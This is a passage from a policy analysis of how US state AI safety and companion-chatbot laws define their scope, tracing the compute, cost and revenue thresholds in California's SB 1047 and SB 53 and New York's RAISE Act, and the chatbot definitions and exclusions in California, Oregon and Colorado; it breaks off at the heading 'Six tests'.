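Florida's legislators replaced the word "addictive" with features and figures that a company can check. Legislators in California and New York used a figure from the start when they wrote safety laws for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. They first used the amount of computing power a developer used for training, then added its cost, and later considered the developer's revenue.

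Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have required the developer of a "covered model" to test whether the model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut it down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September and signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and then rewrote it.

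### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to set a model's weights. For a language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10^26 operations.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quotes Wiener's reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. He said a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, but its ability at any single task is harder to predict. The largest models in early 2024 had been trained with about 10^25 operations, and tests had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener wanted developers to start testing beyond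 10^26 because nobody knew what such models could do. He did not argue that models become dangerous at exactly that point.

Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same number. That number is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and that a small model can be riskier than a large one. Both points have some merit, because training methods improve and a small model trained on virus data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes poetry. But they are mainly reasons to cover more models, which the coalition did not want.

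### The leftover "in 2024"

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes the definition in the bill as introduced. The definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and models that could be expected to perform similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Read literally, the first criterion did not apply to anything trained after 2024. A model trained in 2026 with ten times as much computing power would have met only the second, vaguer criterion.

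Senate staff explained in a footnote that the drafters had meant to remove "in 2024" from the first test during an earlier round of amendments, and that Wiener had agreed to delete it. The phrase was gone from that test by 16 April, as printed in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The second test kept it. That test compared a new model with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so the standard would stay the same as training methods improved.

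The deletion corrected a technical mistake that was visible in the text and that staff recorded at the time. The new wording did what Wiener had intended, but it also broadened the bill's literal scope, which no company had asked for.

Another technical complaint had less success. *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (2024), published by the research lab Answer.AI, pointed out that the bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" in words meant for AI systems. The Senate committee had adapted this wording from definitions by the OECD, the EU and an American standards agency. The post proposed replacing "model" with "system". That would have made the terms consistent, but it could also have left models uncovered, a gap that EU legislators avoided by regulating both. The final SB 1047 attached the description to "artificial intelligence" and left "model" undefined. SB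 53 later returned to defining a model as a kind of system.

### From "or" to "and"

The 5 June 2024 version dropped the similar-performance test and added a cost threshold. It covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing power would cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

Suppose a chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training with 10^26 operations then takes 2 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 56 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the training costs $111 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1, the same training costs $56 million and the bill no longer covers an identical model.

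If *p* is the price of a chip-hour in dollars, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10^26 / *p* operations. The price test has no effect while a chip-hour costs more than $1.80. Below that price, it sets the threshold instead of the compute test, and the threshold rises to 1.8 × 10^26 operations at $1 and 3.6 × 10^26 at 50 cents. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026, which would have raised the threshold slightly further.

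Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* called the change "The Big Flip" because a law that would have grown stricter over time would now grow weaker. It cited estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on an older type of chip. If the lower figure was right, the price test narrowed the bill as soon as it was added.

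The price test also had a good rationale, since a pure compute test would cover training that cost only $14 million once a chip-hour cost 25 cents. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, admitted that the change might matter little in practice. The biggest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million, so models that fell below the price threshold would be less capable than the best ones. Developers of those models could already avoid most duties through an exemption for models no more capable than ones known to be safe.

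Two weeks later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed that exemption, which left the price test as the main way for less advanced models to fall outside the bill's scope. The committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also proposed letting a new state agency change the threshold for the number of operations from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. Staff conceded that legislators might have to change the price test if computing became cheaper and models trained with 10^26 operations proved dangerous.

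At $1 a chip-hour, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 without covering any more models, because every model between 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million to train. It could have narrowed the definition at any time, but could have broadened it only if chips became expensive again.

The June amendment made two changes for different reasons. Dropping the similar-performance test had a technical justification, since Senate staff had asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The new price test did not address that question. Wiener had written in May that he was considering changes to "covered model" after meeting start-ups, academics and open-source developers. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said of the price test, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported.

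The law firm Akin's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had already described 10^26 operations as costing more than $100 million when the bill was new. The amendment made that estimate a legal condition, which would keep excluding cheaper models after 2024. Wiener seems to have hoped this interest-group change would reduce opposition, but it did not reduce it much. That summer From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill, counted more than 140 start-ups on an open letter against it led by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

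### Who answers for a modified model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. The bill had to settle when the person who fine-tunes a model, and not its original developer, becomes responsible for it. Its drafters tried four answers in five months:

- In April, any model built from another one remained the original developer's responsibility, however much work someone else had done on it.
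- On 5 June, responsibility moved to the person who fine-tuned the model if they used more than 25 percent of the original training compute.
- On 18 June, the Assembly committee's text set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations.
- In August, a cost of more than $10 million became a second condition.

Without the first change, a developer that published its model's weights could have been liable for a very different model that someone else built from them. The fixed limit was also easier to apply than a percentage because nobody had to know how much computing power the original developer had used.

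Assembly staff doubted that a limit as high as 3 × 10^25 operations matched the risk. According to leaked figures that staff thought roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion text fragments. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 fragments, which is 65 million times less. The original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety against anything others could do to it with computing up to that limit, and staff were not sure this was possible.

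The $10 million condition added in August responded to open-source developers. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, it meant that smaller fine-tuning projects would never create duties and that no agency could change this. At 2024 prices, the condition excluded almost nobody. With the same chips, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours, which cost $33 million at $2 an hour. The condition would have had an effect only at prices below 60 cents an hour.

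The drafters also introduced a mistake. As passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) repeats the $10 million clause in its definition of a "covered model derivative", a modified copy that the original developer must still guard against. Under the literal wording, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy altered for $50,000 would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, unless it was combined with other software. The developer would have had no duty to prevent harm from the cheap modifications that had worried Assembly staff. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, so the gap was almost certainly an accident.

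### What investors and Anthropic asked for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the $100 million test was "largely meaningless". It said even young start-ups routinely spent more than that on training, and mentioned several that had raised well over $100 million. But the test applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to what a company had raised.

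The firm also warned that at least three existing models, GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1, had passed 3 × 10^25 operations and that the number of such models would soon triple. That limit applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and none of the three was a fine-tuned version of one, so none would have been covered. The firm's comparison with the export controls of the 1990s was stronger. Those rules limited sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone, which shows how quickly a fixed number goes out of date. However, the price test already protected start-ups from that problem.

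The firm was right on one point, because the fine-tuning limit had no minimum cost at the time of its letter. Legislators added the $10 million condition two weeks later.

Anthropic (2024) had already proposed the same figure in a letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which asked for a limit of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It argued that a dollar figure would be more predictable and would keep the duties on companies with more resources. The letter is a likely source of the August condition because the amount matches and the timing fits, although open-source developers also wanted a minimum.

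Legislators left out the 10 percent option, which would have raised the limit for expensive models. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's limit would have been $100 million. Under the final text, someone who fine-tuned that model could become responsible for the modified version after spending about $17 million, if a chip-hour cost $1. Anthropic's version would therefore have left the original developers, including Anthropic, responsible for more modified models, and fewer of the businesses that build on their models would have become responsible.

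Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed agency and give an existing one the power to raise the thresholds. Legislators dropped the new agency but let the existing one, at least nominally, raise or lower the compute threshold. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that legislators had adopted many of its amendments and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Most of Anthropic's requests concerned the bill's duties. Any version of the definition would have covered its future models, so it had more to gain from lighter duties than from a narrower scope.

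### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, and convened a group of experts to provide one. The group published its final report in June 2025.

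Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow that report. The bill now required developers to publish safety plans and reports instead of imposing liability for unsafe models. The July 2025 version applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. From 2027 the attorney general could update the definition, but had to consider whether developers could tell in advance if the law covered them and whether outsiders could check. Computing power and its cost are both hard for outsiders to check, because only the developer knows exactly how many chips it used and for how long.

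On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee added a second condition, annual revenue of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) gives the reason as "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The enacted law raised the figure to $500 million and split developers into two groups:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. There is no price test.
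- A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, but only large ones must write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts toward the law's threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it by dividing the training into stages.

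The two groups solve the problem that the "and" was meant to solve, while keeping models within the definition. If chip prices fall and a start-up can train a model with 10^26 operations for $14 million, California will still count the start-up as a frontier developer, but its duties will be modest until its revenue grows. Revenue is also easier to check than training costs.

A revenue test is weak because sales have little to do with danger. A company could raise $2 billion from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and sell nothing. It would have to publish a report when it released the model, but not a plan for managing the risks. The July bill partly addressed this problem by requiring the attorney general to tell legislators if less wealthy developers posed substantial catastrophic risks. The same clause barred the attorney general from extending the definition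 to those developers without a new law.

The committee's reason for the revenue test doesn't explain the increase from $100 million to $500 million, since a company with $400 million in sales is not a small start-up. The higher figure may have been a concession to the Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but the committee wrote its analysis before the increase. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, was unlikely to benefit from the change because its revenue was already well above $500 million.

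Legislators also took back control of the definitions, which the attorney general cannot change under the final law. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the state's Department of Technology recommends updates each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York kept the price test after California dropped it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the legislature in June 2025. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

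The RAISE Act also covered some models that SB 1047 had missed, including those made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. New York's bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This restored part of the coverage California lost when it dropped the similar-performance test, but it depended on how the developer made the model rather than on benchmark results that could be disputed.

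The table shows how four definitions apply to the same chips. The last column describes an efficient model that needed only 5 × 10^25 operations to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024.

| Text | Just over 10^26 operations, at $2 a chip-hour | The same training at $1 | Half the operations, similar performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
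| SB 53, enacted 2025 | Covered, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if distilled from a frontier model |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, known as a "chapter amendment", in the next session. Legislators passed the RAISE Act's changes in early 2026, so the definition in the text Hochul signed is not the one that will apply.

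The rewritten Act replaced New York's spending test for large developers with California's revenue test of $500 million. A company that spends $300 million on training its models and has $50 million in annual revenue would have been a large developer under the June text. Under the rewritten Act, the main duties would not apply to it until its revenue grew tenfold.

Technology companies and investors had opposed the June text, and Hochul wanted New York's rules to be closer to California's. The new definition was therefore a compromise made under industry pressure, and the sponsors kept some stricter duties in return. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The new definition also means that a developer no longer has to calculate its size in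 two ways. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

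## Chatbots: California, Oregon and Colorado, 2025 to 2026

A count of computing operations is little help in a law about chatbots, because a small model can keep a lonely teenager talking every night just as a frontier model can. Several families have blamed chatbots for a child's suicide, and legislators who wanted to prevent more deaths had to define the kind of chatbot they were worried about. Some based the definition on what a chatbot can do, some on what its maker designed it to do, and others covered nearly every chatbot and then wrote exclusions.

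California and New York passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, that October. It requires operators of a "companion chatbot" to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm that includes referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

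### "Capable of meeting a user's social needs"

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes the definition in SB 243. A companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and being able to sustain a relationship across several conversations.

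The word "capable" makes the definition much broader than the name suggests. Most people may use a general assistant to write emails and fix spreadsheets, but if it remembers earlier conversations, a user can tell it about her day every evening and it can ask the next evening how things turned out. The assistant is capable of this even if the company never planned for it. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

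A chatbot that forgets everything when the user closes the window can hardly sustain a relationship across conversations. Developers have been adding memory to general assistants since 2024, so the definition now covers more products without having been amended, as Schuett expected of definitions based on capability. The definition is also harder to apply than a compute threshold, because no test measures whether a program is capable of meeting someone's social needs.

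California excluded bots used only for customer service or for a business's internal work. It also excluded video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, provided they lack the capabilities that worried legislators. A game character must keep to the game and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A voice assistant loses its exclusion if it sustains a relationship or is likely to provoke an emotional response.

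A second California bill that year, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, based its ban on what a chatbot could do. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit interaction. Almost any language model can produce such text if a user tries hard enough, so a strict reading would have kept minors from using nearly all of them. Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared that result, but promised to work on a new one the next year.

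### The same definition with heavier duties

California's next round of chatbot legislation began with a ballot measure, as its privacy law had in 2018. In early 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing an initiative on chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature, and the sponsors paused the campaign. Padilla's SB 1119 and Assemblymember Wicks's AB 2023 then took up parts of the initiative. Both bills kept the definition of "companion chatbot" from SB 243.

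Most of the arguments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded on AB 2023 were about the duties it would impose. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators made its requirements less prescriptive, and a group representing start-ups complained about costs. The Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill was too weak.

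Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, it added exclusions for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use and for employers that provide one to their own staff. Both look like technical corrections, because a law about children had little reason to cover a company's office assistant, and nobody would gain much by disguising a children's companion chatbot as one.

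The unchanged definition now has much larger consequences. Under SB 243, the maker of a general assistant could comply as a precaution simply by adding a notice and a crisis procedure. Under SB 1119, an operator must find out every user's age or treat every user as a child. An operator that allows children must also assess risks before release, undergo independent audits and switch off the chatbot's long-term memory by default. Switching memory off by default probably doesn't exempt the chatbot from the law, because the system is still capable of remembering. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

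An operator that keeps children out has far fewer duties but must still check ages. A company unsure whether its assistant can meet "social needs" therefore has more reason to argue about the definition than it did a year earlier.

### Able, designed, or mainly conversational

*Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, July 2026) compared the laws of eleven states and a Hawaii bill then awaiting the governor's signature, and found three kinds of definition.

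California, Connecticut and Washington use the capability test. Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island cover only chatbots designed to simulate a sustained relationship. To qualify, a chatbot must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any AI service open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation", whether or not it can act as a companion.

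The general assistant with a memory is probably covered in California, and it is covered in Colorado unless an exclusion applies. It may fall outside Oregon's law because it might never ask about a user's feelings on its own initiative. A company can also deliberately design a chatbot to wait for the user to raise an emotional subject. The company can then argue that the chatbot is not a "companion", even if it goes on to discuss the subject for three hours.

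Oregon's narrow definition is easier to defend as a match for the law's aim because it covers only products meant to create an emotional bond. But a teenager can also form such a bond with a product that isn't meant to create one. Colorado's definition avoids that gap, but on its own it would also cover a bank's help-desk chatbot, so the law depends on exclusions to narrow its scope.

### Six bills that resembled Oregon's

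Oregon passed its law, SB 1546, in March 2026. Later that month Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho had much the same structure, with three differences that favoured companies:

- Every bill except Georgia's excluded chatbots housed within another service.
- The bills limited lawsuits, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone.
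- The bills carefully limited when an operator had to treat someone as a child. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's protections applied only to account holders.

The first difference is in scope. If a law excluded chatbots built into other products, it would cover a chatbot in its own app but not the same model behind a button in an email program. Meta, which offers its chatbot inside Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google, which offers its own inside Gmail, would gain much more from this exclusion than OpenAI, which reaches most of its users through a separate app.

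Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on 18 March. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exclusions or Google's part in writing them. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the bills part of a "well-documented playbook" in which lobbyists supply whole texts and amendments, then use other groups to make the support look local. Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, feared that legislators would think they had fixed the problem when the protections for minors were still missing.

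Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, gave a different account. He said he had not seen any model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" as it discussed individual provisions with legislators. The Chamber objected to the bills' rules on when an operator must treat someone as a child. It thought Hawaii's rules could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users' behaviour.

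Google is on record as supporting three bills, but not as writing any exclusion. LobbyPlag had lobbyists' papers to work from, whereas this comparison is between bills. Similar wording shows that the bills have a common source, but a legislator in Idaho can copy a bill from Hawaii without speaking to a company. Bagchi's account is also compatible with considerable company influence, since a company that asks for the same clause in every state will produce similar bills without circulating a complete one.

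Colorado's bill covered general chatbots from the day its sponsors filed it, while Oregon's law covers only chatbots designed as companions. Colorado's bill was therefore stricter for a chatbot in its own app.

By early July 2026, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska all had chatbot laws. Nebraska enacted its law through LB 525 after a different bill, which Transformer had listed, stalled in committee. Eichen and Leong did not include Arizona in their count.

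### Colorado's exclusions, version by version

Representatives Sean Camacho and Javier Mabrey introduced HB 26-1263 on 19 February 2026. The Denver Gazette reported that it was modelled on California's law and on proposals in other states. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) had six exclusions as introduced and eleven as amended on the House floor on 20 April. A Senate committee then changed several of them on 5 May through amendment L.019.

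| Excluded product | Introduced text | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for developers and researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature within another program | Yes | No | Yes, except companion-like tools and social media features |
| Tool for a "narrow and discrete topic" | Yes | Only if it cannot produce sexual content or "maintain" dialogue on suicide or self-harm | Same as House |
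| Assistant for a consumer device | Yes, if it works by voice | By voice or text, with the same condition | The same, with "encourage" in place of "maintain" |
| Products marketed to businesses | Yes | Yes, for listed purposes | Same as House |
| A business's internal tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping and customer service | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Video games and theme parks (two exclusions) | Not listed | Only if dialogue keeps to the game or park | Same as House |
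| Health-care organisations (two exclusions) | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| School tools | Not listed | Only if "narrowly tailored" and not companion-like | The words "narrowly tailored" deleted |

The introduced bill unconditionally excluded any chatbot built into a program that was not itself a chatbot service. This exempted both a help button in a tax program and an artificial friend inside a social network. Excluding the help button could pass for a technical correction, because people don't think of tax software as a chatbot, but excluding the artificial friend could not, because regulating such chatbots was close to the bill's main purpose.

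In March, a person who had spoken with legislators told Transformer that the legislators might amend the bill to remove such exclusions. This one was gone by 20 April. Several of the six new exclusions appear to replace parts of it. A retailer's shopping bot, a video game character and a reading aid in school software would usually have been features within another program, and each now had its own clause. Replacing one open exclusion with a list made the law's scope clearer and forced legislators to decide which industries to exempt.

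The list also looks like a set of separate requests, since few drafters would think of "location-based entertainment" unprompted. The amendments do not name anyone who asked for it, so the wording is only weak evidence of an interest-group change. That exclusion does little harm because a theme park character must keep to topics related to the park. The two health-care exclusions have no such condition, although suicide comes up more often with hospital patients than with theme park visitors. Legislators may have been willing to exclude hospitals because hospitals have medical duties of their own.

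House members also added "adaptive" to the main definition, so that it covers only services that simulate conversation through adaptive communications. This probably excludes old phone menus and bots that only choose among fixed replies. California's law already used the word, and the change looks like a technical correction.

### Tools that "cannot" talk about suicide

Camacho himself proposed the condition on narrow-topic tools, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment*. Without it, a company could have avoided the law by calling its product a "relationship coach" and claiming that relationships were a narrow and discrete topic. Under the condition, that claim fails if the coach can produce sexual content or keep up a conversation about self-harm.

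California's definition covers a chatbot because of an ability it has, while Colorado's condition excludes a tool only if it lacks certain abilities. It is difficult to show that a language model "cannot" do something, because a determined user may get past both its training to refuse and any filter on its answers. A strict reading would limit the exclusion to tools that only choose among prepared answers, while under a loose reading an ordinary safety filter would be enough. The statute does not specify which reading is correct.

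The phrase "related to suicidal ideation" is also broad. Suppose a company sells families an app that only helps pupils with English literature. A pupil who asks about Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech will start a dialogue related to suicidal ideation, and a good tutor must be able to continue it. The app therefore probably loses the exclusion. A similar tool that a school bought for its classes could qualify for the exclusion for school tools, which has no condition about suicide.

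A tool that qualifies for the exclusion has no duty to refer anyone to a crisis line. A cooking assistant that refuses to discuss self-harm meets the condition even if it offers a desperate user nothing else. It could give a hotline number and end the conversation without "maintaining" a dialogue, but the bill would not require it to. Legislators could have solved this by applying the crisis procedure to every chatbot and exempting these tools only from the other duties.

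The Senate committee addressed part of the problem for voice assistants with Amendment L.019, which replaced "maintain" with "encourage". Under the House wording, an assistant that asked a distressed user whether she was safe, and then offered to call someone, might have "maintained" a dialogue about suicide and so lost its exclusion. The company would have been safest if the assistant said nothing. The new wording lets the assistant respond.

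That fix went further than the problem required, since an exception for crisis referrals would have been enough. An assistant can now discuss suicide at length and keep its exclusion as long as it doesn't encourage the conversation. The change also affects more than kitchen speakers, because the House had already extended the exclusion to assistants that work by text. A phone is a consumer electronic device, and phone makers now use general chatbots as built-in assistants. To qualify for the exclusion, such a chatbot would still have to be unable to produce sexual content.

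The committee changed the word only for device assistants. The condition on narrow-topic tools kept "maintain", so the change did not help the literature tutor. If the purpose was to allow a humane reply, the same reason applies to narrow-topic tools. The committee probably either overlooked them or acted on a request made on behalf of device makers, but the record does not show which.

### The feature exclusion returns

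Senator Iman Jodeh, a sponsor of the bill, proposed L.019, which restored the exclusion for a feature within another program but added limits that addressed the critics' main examples. To qualify, the feature could not be designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, and it could not be part of a social media platform.

As published by the Colorado General Assembly, the clause excludes a feature within another program "that is not" designed for companionship "and that is not" a conversational AI service or a social media feature. Poor drafting leaves it unclear whether these conditions describe the feature or the program.

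If the words describe the feature, the clause is circular and excludes nothing, because a feature falls outside the definition of a conversational AI service only if it is not a conversational AI service. The list of calculators and spreadsheets in Colorado's 2024 law on AI has the same flaw. If the words describe the surrounding program, the clause has an effect, but the limit on social media may not. A social network is not a feature of itself, so its chatbot could fall outside the definition. A judge would probably try to give every part some effect and hold that chatbots on social media remain covered, but legislators could have avoided the question by splitting the clause into two sentences.

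Even on the reading legislators presumably wanted, the companionship limit in the Colorado clause depends on what the chatbot was designed to do. A chatbot in a note-taking app may provide excellent companionship even if no one designed it for that. California's capability test would probably cover such a chatbot, but the Colorado clause would not.

The table compares four products under California's law and the three Colorado texts. It assumes that the tutor is the literature app sold to families, that the shopping bot runs on a retailer's website, and that the social network's chatbot remembers its users.

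| Product | California, SB 243 | Colorado, introduced | Colorado, House text | Colorado, Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework tutor | Covered if it can meet a pupil's social needs | Probably excluded | Probably covered | Probably covered, unless it is a feature of a larger program |
| Voice assistant | Excluded, unless it sustains a relationship or stirs emotion | Excluded | Excluded if it cannot produce sexual content or maintain dialogue on suicide | Excluded if it cannot produce sexual content or encourage dialogue on suicide |
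| Shopping bot | Excluded if used only for customer service | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chatbot inside a social network | Probably covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered, if judges read the clause as intended |

Every version of the Colorado bill excludes a shopping bot designed primarily for commerce, even if it remembers a customer and asks about her mood. According to Eichen and Leong, the Georgia and Washington laws bring customer service bots back into scope if they sustain relationships or draw out emotional responses.

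L.019 also changed the definition of an operator. The introduced bill covered a person that "develops and makes publicly available" a service, which might have missed a company that only resold one. The House text covered any entity that "controls access" to a service, which could have included a library with a login page. To address both problems, the Senate committee restored the introduced wording and added anyone who offers the service to a consumer. The final act adopted this definition.

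### Who wanted what

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026) lists the witnesses at the Senate committee's hearing. Health and consumer groups, the Colorado PTA and the state's Boys & Girls Clubs supported the bill. Mothers Against Media Addiction, Parents Rise, the National Parents Union and several bereaved or worried parents opposed it as too weak. Children's Hospital Colorado asked for amendments. The summary names no witness from a technology company, although Transformer found in March that the industry outspokenly supported the bill. The committee adopted L.019 without objection, minutes after Jodeh explained it.

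Opponents included Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, died by suicide in 2023. Montoya said a chatbot had sexually groomed Juliana and done nothing when she spoke of suicide. The Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Montoya as saying that technology companies "undoubtedly" shaped the bill behind the scenes, though she gave no evidence of this in the passages quoted. She objected mainly to wording outside the definition that requires operators to take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content, because she thought it let companies decide what was possible.

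*Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor's Desk* (2026), by the health advocacy group Healthier Colorado, defends the phrase on the grounds that it covers anything a system is able to do, so a company could not cite cost as an excuse. On that reading, the phrase is stricter than the "reasonable" measures in the introduced bill. But no filter catches everything, and a company could reply that complete prevention is not feasible for anyone.

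A single floor amendment by Camacho added both the phrase and the condition on narrow-topic tools. It also raised the penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 and made each unlawful output a separate violation. Together, the narrower exclusion, higher fines and changed standard of care look like a compromise, although critics and supporters disagree about which side the change to the standard of care favoured.

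The return of the feature exclusion is also best classed as a bargained change. Companies that add chatbots to existing products regained some of the protection they had in the introduced bill, and the parents who worried about social media kept the coverage they had won in the House. Neither the amendment nor the hearing summary identifies the company or group that asked for the change.

### The signed act

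After L.019, senators adopted four more amendments on the floor on 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), so the committee's wording is only a guide to the enacted exclusions. One of the four, by Senator Kyle Mullica, required chatbots to shut down sexual conversations with minors. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 11, the House accepted the changes and passed it again 42 to 22, and Governor Polis signed it on 29 May.

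The exclusion for narrow topics changed once more before the act was signed. In limiting it, the House and Senate committee texts had mentioned only suicide and self-harm. According to the privacy think tank FPF (2026), the signed act also limits the exclusion for services that produce dialogue about harm to others. The law therefore covers more tools and addresses the danger that a user plans to hurt someone else.

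Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska exclude services for a narrow and discrete purpose without these limits, according to FPF. Connecticut excludes narrow tools unless their primary function is to discuss mental health. Colorado's condition is the most demanding of these because it depends on what the tool can output, regardless of the purpose its maker sells it for.

In July 2026, FPF asked the state's attorney general to explain the phrase "narrow and discrete topic" with examples. FPF thought bots for billing, order tracking and appointments were clearly narrow, and a general wellness assistant probably was not. Tutoring tools and workplace assistants were harder to classify because they may start with one purpose, then store information about the user and move into open conversation.

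On 11 August the state filed draft rules for both this act and its new law on automated decisions, and the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) invited formal comments. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

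## How to tell a technical correction from a change made under pressure

Legislators rarely admit that they rewrote a definition for a company, and companies usually call the changes they request clarifications. A drafter who receives such a request, or a reader who sees the result years later, has to judge why the definition changed from the wording and the circumstances. Six tests help, although each can mislead.

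Suppose a council bans vehicles from a park and defines a vehicle as a machine with wheels and a motor, then learns that it has banned electric wheelchairs. It amends the definition to exclude "machines with an electric motor". Wheelchair users can enter the park again, but so can rental scooters and electric cars.

### Six tests

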